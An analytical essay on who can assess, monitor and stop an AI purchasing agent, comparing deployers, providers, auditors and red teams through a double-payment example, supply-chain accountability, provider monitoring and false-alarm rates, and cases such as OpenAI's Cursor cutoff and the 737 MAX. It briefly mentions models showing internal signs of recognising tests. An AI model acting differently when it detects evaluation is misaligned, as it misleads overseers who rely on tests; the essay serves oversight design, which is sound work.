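The table below assumes each party can hire any skills it needs. "Alone" means the party can do the task for the whole purchasing agent with the access and authority it already has. "With help" means someone else must first supply access, records or criteria. "Unable" means the party could do the task only by taking over another party's role. The table has no column for the software firm that built the agent, though that firm supplies much of the help.

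| Task | Red team | Standards body | Auditor | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Unable | With help | Unable | With help | Alone |
| Search for unknown failures | With help | Unable | With help | With help | Alone |
| Test against criteria | With help | Unable | With help | With help | Alone |
| Verify claims and records | Unable | Unable | With help | Unable | Unable |
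| Watch operation | Unable | Unable | With help | With help | With help |
| Intervene | Unable | Unable | Unable | Alone | Alone |
| Decide on reliance | Unable | Unable | Unable | Unable | Alone |

The manufacturer, as the deployer, comes closest to doing everything. It can set its own limits, test its agent with forged invoices, cut off the agent's access to the bank account and refuse to use the agent. It can find failures without anyone's permission, but its tests often won't explain them, because the cause may be in the software firm's code or in the model. It cannot verify its own claims for other people, because a bank that lends to the manufacturer will want someone else to confirm them.

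No single party can watch the whole operation, because the provider sees the model's requests while the manufacturer sees the payments and the clerks' approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a group that includes a former head of the American national bank regulator, explains why outsiders need those approval records. If a clerk approves every payment by reflex, the agent is effectively unsupervised, whatever its settings. The draft suggests checking how long clerks take and how often they reject a payment. It also suggests inserting incorrect proposals to see whether the clerks notice, with the software blocking these before any money moves.

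Some of the other cells are debatable. Auditors already help clients write criteria, but the table marks them as unable to because whoever helps write the criteria should not also judge the agent by them. A red team can disprove a claim that the agent resists forged invoices, but checking a year of records would be an audit. The provider can intervene alone, but only by suspending the software firm's whole account.

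### Conflicts between roles

The gaps in the table come from five conflicts. Some would disappear under better laws, and others would not.

Assessors rarely have both inside access and independence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors, who interview everyone from a system's managers to the people it affects. The paper reports trials on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Both trials depended on the organisation's willingness to answer questions, so they provide little evidence of how the procedure would work with an unwilling one. A law can compel organisations to cooperate, as it compels banks to cooperate with examiners. The conflict between access and independence therefore results mainly from present contracts and laws. Giving outsiders access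 is much easier than making insiders independent, since no contract can make an employee independent of her employer.

A party that both writes criteria and judges by them, as AIUC does, has a reason to make them lenient. Laws could separate the two jobs, or an outside body could supervise whoever does both, as happens with BSI. The conflict is manageable, but only if someone who didn't write the criteria can say when one is too lenient.

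No single exercise can leave a red team completely free to choose its attacks and also be completely repeatable. A red team that must use the same attacks on every agent cannot follow up anything odd it notices, and a supplier can prepare for attacks it knows about. Hsu and colleagues face a similar choice over where to test. Tests in a company's own systems come closest to real use, but their results cannot be compared with another company's. A shared environment makes comparison possible, though tests there may not predict how the agent behaves at work. One organisation can still run both kinds of exercise at different times and make each successful attack a fixed test, so the conflict between freedom and repeatability alone does not require two organisations.

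It is harder for an auditor to be both constantly present and detached, because no contract can make an auditor who blocks payments a detached judge of them. Constant presence can also make people less alert. Hsu and colleagues cite research on automation in which people who supervise a system that usually works become slow and disengaged. Someone who watches payments without the power to stop them can stay more detached, but then someone else has to block payments.

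The last conflict is between seeing across many customers and knowing one workplace well. The provider can spot a forgery that reaches many companies, but the manufacturer's purchasing clerk knows that this supplier never changes its bank account in August. Contracts could let the manufacturer report rejected invoices to the provider and the provider send back warnings. Most of the conflict would remain, because a provider cannot learn the habits of thousands of workplaces and the manufacturer should not read its competitors' invoices.

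### The accountability horizon

Even a party with no conflict of interest may not know who else is involved. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often no one beyond that. The model provider knows the software firm as a customer. It may know that a manufacturer uses the product, but it probably does not know which bank pays the invoices. The manufacturer may not know which model its agent runs on, let alone who labelled the model's training data.

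This makes it hard to assess risk, because an assessor needs both the provider's knowledge of how it made the model and the deployer's knowledge of what it uses the model for. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably. Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, based on interviews with companies that use or assess AI, finds the same gap between the system as built and the system as deployed. Fathom promotes assurance, so it may have an interest in this finding, but providers' own difficulties in following customers' agents are also evidence of the gap.

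Dave Garland, who invests in property technology, told Fathom that sellers present the reputation of the underlying model as proof that their own product works. He compares this to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable, even though someone else has fitted a faulty steering wheel.

How far a company can see along its supply chain depends partly on providers' commercial choices. Major providers depend little on any one customer, so they can offer small companies take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Cobbe and colleagues suggest identity checks on customers, tracing of data between companies, and monitoring for misuse, but add that the checks and monitoring reveal only one or two steps of the chain. The chain may also differ between runs, because the result of one step can determine which service handles the next. It varies even more when agents choose their own tools. A contract can require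 the software firm to list its suppliers, but it cannot list services that the agent has not yet discovered.

### When every part passes

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes what can go wrong when nobody examines how a system's components work together. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's AI service classifies the combined information as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component did roughly what its makers intended.

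Neumann and Singh argue that neither common kind of test would work well here. A test of the language model alone would never involve the database. A test of the finished chatbot might reveal the needless report, but would probably not show which component caused it. They call such chains of effects cascades. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades happen, so it establishes a gap in testing but not how much harm the gap causes.

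The purchasing agent could fail in a similar way after its provider updates the model:

- The new model checks each supplier's account more carefully. This makes it more accurate but slower, and a typical invoice now takes 40 seconds instead of 10. It passes the provider's tests.
- The software firm's code restarts any job that has not finished after 30 seconds, so that a lost connection does not leave an invoice unpaid. It passed the firm's tests with the old model.
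- The manufacturer requires a clerk's approval above €10,000, and this rule works.
- The bank carries out every authorised payment, as it should.

An invoice for €8,000 arrives, and the code starts a second run while the first is still checking the account. The ledger shows the invoice as unpaid, so both runs pay it, and the manufacturer loses €8,000 until it can get the money back.

Adding up test results for the separate parts would not reveal the double payment. Suppose the provider shows that model errors spoil at most 1% of runs, and the software firm shows the same for errors in its code. Together, these errors spoil at most 2% of runs. That 2% doesn't include the double payment, because the model and the code both passed their own tests. Cobbe and colleagues write more generally that statistical guarantees may not hold for a combination of parts, and that different assessors may have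 assumed different attackers. To find the fault, somebody has to run the assembled agent with the new model and a slow invoice.

The problem grows when the supplier uses an agent too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern all the agents and be able to change any of them, several organisations may put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. If the supplier's agent sends a fresh invoice whenever it gets no reply within an hour, and the purchasing agent treats each one as new, the manufacturer can fix only its own side. Under agreed rules it could require every invoice to carry a permanent number, but over public infrastructure it can only refuse invoices that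 lack one.

### What must pass between the parties after an update

A fault like the double payment is easiest to prevent if each company tells the next one what has changed. They would have to pass on the following findings.

| From | To | What must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Software firm | Notice before the switch, known changes in behaviour and speed, and time to test against the old version |
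| Software firm | Red team | The assembled agent with the new model, and every attack that worked before |
| Red team | Software firm, and the provider if the fault is in the model | Each failure, with the steps to reproduce it |
| Software firm | Manufacturer | Test results for the whole agent, and a list of earlier results that no longer apply |
| Manufacturer | Auditor | The date of the switch, new settings, approval records and bank statements |
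| Auditor | Manufacturer and its bank | Whether the last opinion still holds |
| Manufacturer | Software firm and provider | Wrongful payments since the switch |
| Red team and software firm | Standards body | Kinds of failure that keep coming back |

In the double-payment case, the word "speed" in the first row matters most. A provider might well describe a slower, more careful model as a pure improvement, and the software firm would then have no reason to check its 30-second limit. If the provider's notice doesn't prompt that check, the next good chance to catch the problem is a test of the whole agent. If the test misses it too, the manufacturer has to notice the two payments on its bank statement.

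Somebody has to receive these messages. Levy and Berger propose that each agent have a map of everything it depends on and a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions it must meet to be fit for use. A program checks the conditions on a schedule and after any relevant change, and reports failures to a named owner. One check is whether the agent still has a valid owner after people change jobs. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all six scenarios they tried, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and did not measure how many real faults it would miss. The prototype also runs on a language model, so a model update could break the checker along with the agent.

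Hsu and colleagues propose an expiry rule for the test results themselves. Their "Agent Reliability Profile" records how independently an agent works, where it works, what it may do and what contains it. The profile normally lapses if the agent gains a more consequential kind of action, loses an important control or gets a new model that could change the tested behaviour. As in Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading, the weakest part sets the overall level, so the whole profile counts as asserted if the manufacturer only asserts that its clerks read the invoices.

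The profile is one of five layers in their scheme. Developers and benchmark bodies test models and products. Boards, auditors and certifiers deal with how a company manages its AI. A named owner answers for the particular deployment, with an independent assessor where the risk justifies one. Credentials establish which agent is acting and for whom, and the operator's controls determine whether each action may go ahead. Good test results for a model or product can reduce the work needed on a particular deployment but cannot replace it, which is a more formal version of Garland's complaint about engines. The scheme is useful because it shows which layer each finding belongs to. It does not oblige a provider to announce a change, so a contract still has to require that.

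### Three candidates for doing everything

A public agency with legal powers is the strongest candidate to do all the work alone. It needs no fee from the companies it examines, and a law can let it demand records and stop an agent. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, for things such as aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides the work into developing methods, collecting evidence, judging the evidence and auditing the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where the possible harm was serious and uncertain, the checks were intrusive, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

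In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge the evidence and audit the auditors, but the plants' own staff help collect that evidence, and all the parties help develop the methods. Private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, partly because there are too many devices and accounts for an agency to examine. The study describes who does what but does not measure which regimes work best, so it cannot show that a more complete public monopoly would fail. It shows only that none of the nine regimes has one.

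Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to the most capable models or involve sensitive information. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine companies' management and security and run simpler tests. They estimate that an American or European agency would need hundreds of auditing staff, and up to a dozen people to investigate a single threat. With a dozen people per threat, 300 people could investigate 25 threats at once. These estimates are rough and leave out products built on the models, which are far more numerous. Hsu and colleagues note that one bank, BNY, reports 20,000 employees building agents.

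More money would solve the agency's staffing problem, but an agency that has approved the purchasing agent would still have a reason to defend that approval after a fraud. Another party, such as a court, a parliament or a public audit office, can check the agency.

A single certification company could avoid some of an agency's slowness. AIUC already combines several of the jobs, and a larger company could write the criteria, attack the agent, certify it and then monitor it at work. But if its monitors noticed the double payment in March, reporting it would show that the certificate was wrong, and the company might lose clients. The company might report it anyway, but the manufacturer's bank could not tell a month without failures from a month with a concealed one. A second firm could restore some trust by inspecting the monitoring records, but then one company would no longer be doing all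 the work. The certification company would also need a law or a contract to get the provider's records.

A provider's internal audit department has the opposite strengths. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that internal auditors are employees who report to the board instead of the managers they examine. In principle they can see everything. They know how the company works, can follow a repair over several years, and do not have to send secrets outside the company. Such a department could have asked OpenAI's managers in early July why staff had let the cyber test continue after the June alert.

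An auditor would have to work quickly. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out about every 110 days, and that even a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks, roughly 40% to 50% of that time. They also warn against relying on an audit of management alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the American credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures but had not fixed a known weakness. An auditor who read the paperwork without testing the systems might have been satisfied.

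Outsiders may still see internal audit as a company assessing itself. Reporting to the board protects an auditor from the head of research, but the board also wants the company to succeed. Auditors who come from a technical team may have to examine controls they recently designed, unless the company requires a waiting period. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. This is a sensible use of both, and it implies that the internal audit department should not do everything itself. The department also would not learn what the purchasing agent paid, because the provider's board has no authority over the manufacturer's ledger.

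### Skills and roles

These candidates fail for different reasons, which people often conflate when they say that no single party can do all the work. One reason given is that no single organization can employ people with all the necessary skills. That is roughly true today, because so few people can assess the most capable models, but training and money could change it. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. An agency or company with enough money could presumably hire attackers, auditors and engineers in the same way.

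The other version of the claim is that no single body can credibly hold all the roles, and this should remain true even after the staff shortage ends. Whoever runs an agent, or has the power to stop it, makes decisions that somebody else must be able to check. Adding staff or creating separate departments would not solve this as long as they all answer to the same board.

This second version matters only when an outsider has to rely on the result. A manufacturer that risks only its own money may reasonably trust its own tests. Even when an outsider is involved, credibility requires only two parties, one that runs the agent and one that is independent of the first. In practice, more are needed because the model, the code and the payments belong to different companies, and few auditors are also good attackers.

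The right number of parties therefore depends on what the agent can do. Girish Nadkarni, who oversees AI at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told Fathom that hiring outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. An agent that can only read the ledger could probably do without an outside auditor, but the case for hiring one is much stronger if the agent can pay €9,000 without approval.

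## Must the provider be an assessor because it sees agents run?

The manufacturer's bank wants someone to vouch for an agent that can pay €9,000 without approval. The model provider looks like a poor choice because it earns money each time the agent runs. But the provider also receives the agent's requests while the agent works, and an outside auditor usually does not. That access doesn't necessarily mean that a proper assessment needs the provider as one of the judges.

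### The argument in four premises

The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. Some of an agent's failures appear only in use.
2. Nobody can detect those failures without records of the agent at work.
3. Only the model provider has those records.
4. Whoever alone has evidence that an assessment needs must be one of the assessors.

It follows that the provider must be an assessor and not only a source of evidence.

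This argument is a reconstruction; companies and officials defend parts of it, but none of those cited here draws the whole conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most capable models, comes fairly close. It holds that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. That is a reason to keep insiders involved, but it concerns their knowledge of the model, not what they see of customers' agents.

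In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, which advises the American president on telecommunications policy, accepted that a company's access helps it assess its own AI systems. It also considered internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time, but thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough because other industries had needed independent checks on management.

The first premise is true. A forger can invent a new attack the day after the last test, and a supplier can redesign its invoices.

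The second and third premises are both plausible only if "records" means something different in each. If it means any trace of what the agent did, the second premise is true but the third is false, because the manufacturer's bank statement is such a trace and would reveal a double payment to someone who had never seen a request to the model. If "records" means only what passes through the provider's servers, the third premise is closer to the truth but the second is false, because the bank statement would be enough to detect the double payment, though not to explain it.

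Even on the narrow meaning, the software firm can keep many of the same records as the provider. The firm sends every request and receives every reply, so it can save the same text and add what its tools did next. Only the provider has the activity inside the model, any reasoning that its service does not return, the decisions of its own filters, and the requests of other customers. If the software firm has downloaded the model, the provider has no records of the agent's work.

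The fourth premise would fail even if the other three were true. A company that applies for a loan may be the only party with its full accounts. Banks therefore ask for an outside audit, and nobody concludes that the company must be one of its own auditors. A more reasonable premise is that a party that alone has the evidence must supply it, and that if it doesn't, the assessor must state what is missing. That premise would give the provider a duty to hand over records but no right to judge them.

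### When evidence is hard to hand over

A defender of the argument can reply that some evidence cannot leave the provider, or is useless once it does. This reply has four versions, all better than the original argument.

The provider can notice patterns across its customers, such as one forged invoice that has reached 50 companies. No auditor could receive every customer's requests and search them for such patterns.

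But the companies could also find the pattern by pooling their reports. Suppose each of the 50 companies has a 10% chance of noticing the forgery, and any that notices tells a shared fraud register. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. In practice, some companies would not report the forgery, and others would have paid by the time one did. The provider might notice after the third copy, so its advantage is mostly speed.

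The provider can also help without judging any agent, by warning its customers that a particular text has reached many accounts. Each company can then check its own inbox. An auditor could test the provider's search by placing harmless marked invoices in several volunteers' accounts and counting how many the provider reports.

**Acting in time.** An auditor who needs a week to form an opinion cannot stop an attack that takes an hour. OpenAI defends this part of the argument in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. It supplies the American military with models only through the cloud, runs the safeguards itself, and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI thinks this protects better against unacceptable use than what rivals do when they rely mainly on usage policies. This is plausible, because a written policy cannot block a request, but OpenAI also has an interest in saying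 so, since the comparison favours its own contract.

Stopping an agent requires much less certainty than judging it unsafe. Suppose a provider's monitor checks a million runs, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It therefore raises 10,098 alarms, of which only 99, or about 1%, are correct. A 1% chance that a run is malicious may justify a short pause while someone at the software firm checks it, but it is far too weak a basis for declaring the agent unsafe. Banks make the same distinction when they block a card without accusing its owner of theft.

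Another risk of the provider's power to stop agents is that customers may take its silence for approval. A provider that has not suspended the purchasing agent may never have examined it. Or it may have looked at the right record and let the agent continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

Researchers can sometimes find evidence in a model's internal activity that is absent from its text, such as signs that it recognises a test. If the model is closed, only the provider can examine this activity or let someone else do so.

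Outsiders can still check such work even if they could not do it from scratch. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can rerun important tests, which often exposes errors in the original or shows that small changes in wording alter the result. They can also ask whether a test measures what the company claims, or whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion.

The Forum adds that a perfect rerun may be impossible if it would expose trade secrets, and that documents describe what a company intended, which may differ from what it runs. These are good reasons to have the provider's engineers present to explain their results, as Goodfire will when it studies the inside of OpenAI's models, but weaker reasons to let those engineers sign the opinion.

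The Forum also concedes that providers may lack the data or expertise for tests in highly specialised or classified areas. A government laboratory, for example, may know far more than any provider about how to recognise help with a biological weapon, so which party is best informed depends on what is being tested.

Customers' requests may contain confidential data, such as price lists or medical files. A provider that has kept those requests can search them without showing them to anyone new, while an auditor would need a copy. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR's embedded staff.

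The manufacturer can release its own requests to answer a question about one agent. For a question about many customers, the auditor can write a program that the provider runs on the data in a protected environment, with only the totals going to the auditor. The auditor would still have to check that the provider ran it on all the data, and the marked invoices could help with that too.

Where none of this is possible, the provider's judgment may be the only one available. In comments to NTIA, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, accepted that companies must do their own evaluations when they cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access. It asked these companies to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test for them and what they would do about a bad result. This is a sensible minimum, but the result is still the company's own claim, because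 publishing the method does not make the evaluator independent.

### Why a provider's opinion would be worth less

All four replies give the provider work to do, but none addresses the provider's interest in the result. NTIA warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It quotes a comment from the engineers' association IEEE that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest".

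The conflict is a little different when the agent belongs to a customer. In the double-payment case, either the provider or the software firm could have prevented the fault. A provider asked to assess the agent would be tempted to blame the firm's 30-second limit, since blaming its own slower model might cost it sales. It would be tempted even if it had no wish to pass a bad agent.

The provider's control of the records makes this harder to detect. Suppose the provider reviews the purchasing agent using its own logs and the same model the agent runs on. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales, the review would get 0 for shared components, 1 for evidence and at most 2 for control, so its overall grade would be 0. If the provider used a different model, the overall grade could rise to 1, but no higher, because the evidence would still come from the provider's own logs.

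Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that even full access to a system yields weak evidence if someone could have fabricated the files. This matters because the argument treats the provider's ability to see agents run as its main qualification. That ability helps the provider learn what happened, but it helps the manufacturer's bank much less, because the bank cannot see the records and has to take the provider's word for them.

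An honest internal review is still valuable, but it may need privacy. BSA, a trade group for software companies, told NTIA that companies forced to publish their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly. BSA's members have an interest in keeping those assessments private, but the worry is reasonable. An engineer will write "we never tested slow invoices" more readily in a note to colleagues than in a public certificate. A provider that had to issue public opinions about its own products might therefore learn less about their faults.

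### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

Many providers also sell agents, so they would have to assess their competitors. For example, OpenAI sells the coding agent Codex and supplied models to a rival, Cursor. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it had but would get no new ones. OpenAI said it was doing this because it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it felt a greater responsibility for how customers would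 use its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had some reason not to wait to see how SpaceX behaved. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner, so it might have lost that right by waiting. It also gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

However, OpenAI does not accuse Cursor itself of misuse in the announcement. It had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and could see how Cursor used its models, but it did not mention any records of that use as a reason for its decision. It acted on its experience with the new owner's other companies, which is a normal way to decide whom to do business with but is not an assessment of an agent.

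International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". The research firm IDC thought the decision made model access "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex (*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). OpenAI may have acted for exactly the reasons it gave, but an outsider cannot tell whether those reasons or the commercial benefit drove the decision. An outsider would have the same difficulty judging any unfavourable opinion OpenAI issued about a rival's agent.

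The cutoff would have done Cursor limited harm. Truell said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts or through cloud services run by Microsoft and Amazon. The software firm behind the purchasing agent would be in a much weaker position if it had built everything on one model, because it would have to adapt its instructions to another model and retest the whole agent.

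OpenAI did not carry out its threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had since renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies.

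Neither company has explained what the protections are. *OpenAI fait volte-face*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, notes that OpenAI has not said why it changed its mind either, and reports speculation that it wanted the revenue before going public. A manufacturer that used Grok Build could not tell from this whether the product had become safer since August.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies how this kind of power affects investment. Its economic model concerns online platforms that can block an AI agent from working in a user's account, so it applies to model providers only by analogy. Economists call the problem hold-up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software firm can spend €200,000 on adapting its agent to one provider's model, and that the work will bring in €300,000. Once the firm has spent the money, the provider can threaten to cut it off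 unless it hands over half of the income. The firm would then keep €150,000 and lose €50,000 overall. If it expects this, it will not do the work, even though the work would have brought in €100,000 more than it cost.

Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. In the first, a platform may block any agent. In the second, users may bring in any agent. In the third, an agent that meets verifiable requirements gets access, and the platform cannot refuse it merely because it is automated. The third does best in their simulations because it reduces hold-up and still lets the platform keep unsafe agents out. They chose the simulation values for illustration and did not estimate them from real disputes.

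Something similar could work for providers. A contract could let the provider refuse a builder that breaks stated rules, and suspend one immediately in an emergency, but not drop a builder that complies. Somebody other than the provider would then have to decide whether the builder complies, because otherwise the provider could still reject any builder by ruling that it had broken the rules.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

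In US aircraft certification, the best-informed party does some of the assessing. Good Morning America explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under a programme mandated by Congress, delegates part of an aircraft's certification to its manufacturer. Boeing's own employees did this work for its aircraft, which they knew better than a visiting official could, much as a provider's engineers know their model better than an outsider could.

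The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, as the 12th variant of an older design, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA.

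MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the aircraft's nose down, was central to the investigation. In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the committee says Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. It also accuses Boeing of playing down the program's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

Boeing had the evidence, and it also made a judgment that affected how closely others would look. A provider could do the same on a smaller scale by describing a model update as minor. Letting the best-informed party help judge does not ensure that the other judges get its information.

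The case does not prove that delegation caused the crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also cites "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, which an outside assessor might have accepted too. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so independence from Boeing did not guarantee a good decision. The committee's report was written by its Democratic majority staff. The FAA's head had told Congress that the certification system was not broken, though he saw room for improvement. Congress later passed a law to correct weaknesses in the delegation programme, according to the House Transportation Committee (2021).

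A provider also differs from Boeing in ways that make it a worse assessor. Boeing's employees acted on behalf of a public regulator that could refuse the certificate, but no such regulator supervises a provider's opinion of the purchasing agent. Boeing also designed the whole aircraft, while the provider supplies only one part of the agent and never sees the bank statement.

Another difference favours the provider. Certification takes place before an aircraft enters service, but the provider's main advantage comes later, while the agent is working. The crashes are therefore weak evidence about whether a provider should watch agents and stop them.

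### When the provider is necessary

The provider is needed as a source of evidence, though not necessarily as an assessor, when a claim depends on something only it can know. The manufacturer can prove without the provider's help that clerks approved every payment above €10,000. But if the software firm claims that its agent ran on the same model version from January to June with all filters on, someone has to get the provider's records. The provider can sign a statement of those facts for the auditor without giving an opinion on whether the agent is safe.

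The provider is necessary as a first responder when it can still stop the model and nobody else can or will stop the harm. This is the case if a criminal built the agent, or if an attack is spreading among customers who do not know about one another. If only the purchasing agent misbehaves, the manufacturer can cut off its access to the bank account instead. A provider that steps in should record its reasons and let somebody else review them afterwards, since most of its alarms may be false.

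An opinion for outsiders does not have to come from the provider. The provider must still judge its own model to decide whether to release it, and outsiders can use that judgment as evidence. Outsiders without access may have no better evidence, but that is a reason to give them access. Until they have it, the bank should treat the provider's judgment like any other company's claim about its product.

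These roles depend on how the manufacturer gets its agent. In the table, "hosted agent" means one the provider runs itself, and "resold model" means one a cloud company runs under its own contract with the software firm.

| Arrangement | Provider as evidence source | Provider as first responder | Provider as issuer of an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Necessary for almost everything except approvals given elsewhere and the bank's own records | Necessary, because it runs the agent; the manufacturer can still block payments | Unsuitable, because it would judge its own product |
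| Agent on a resold model | Necessary for facts about the model; the cloud company has the requests | Necessary for repairs to the model; the cloud company can suspend the account | Unsuitable, because it has an interest in the model's sales and may see little of the agent |
| Agent on open weights | Necessary only for facts about training and known faults | Unable to stop the agent; it can publish a warning and a corrected model | Unsuitable, because it has seen nothing of the agent at work |

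The contract matters more than usual for a hosted agent, because the manufacturer has no software firm to ask for a second copy of the records. If the provider's agent pays a forged invoice, the provider may have the only full account of how that happened. Before the manufacturer connects the agent to its bank account, it should insist on a right to export the records and show them to an auditor.

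When a cloud company resells a provider's model, a warning can fail to reach the company that needs to act on it. If the same forged invoice reaches 50 customers through the cloud service, the cloud company may be the only one able to see the repetition, but it needs the provider to correct the model. Their contract should state who must tell whom, and how soon. The software firm also needs to know whom to call at night, since the provider may have no account to suspend.

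When an agent uses an open-weight model, whoever runs the model has to do most of this work. If the software firm runs it, the firm has to keep the requests and replies, watch for attacks and be able to shut the model down. It can hire another company to help, but it cannot expect the model's provider to warn it about a forged invoice, because the provider does not know that the purchasing agent exists.
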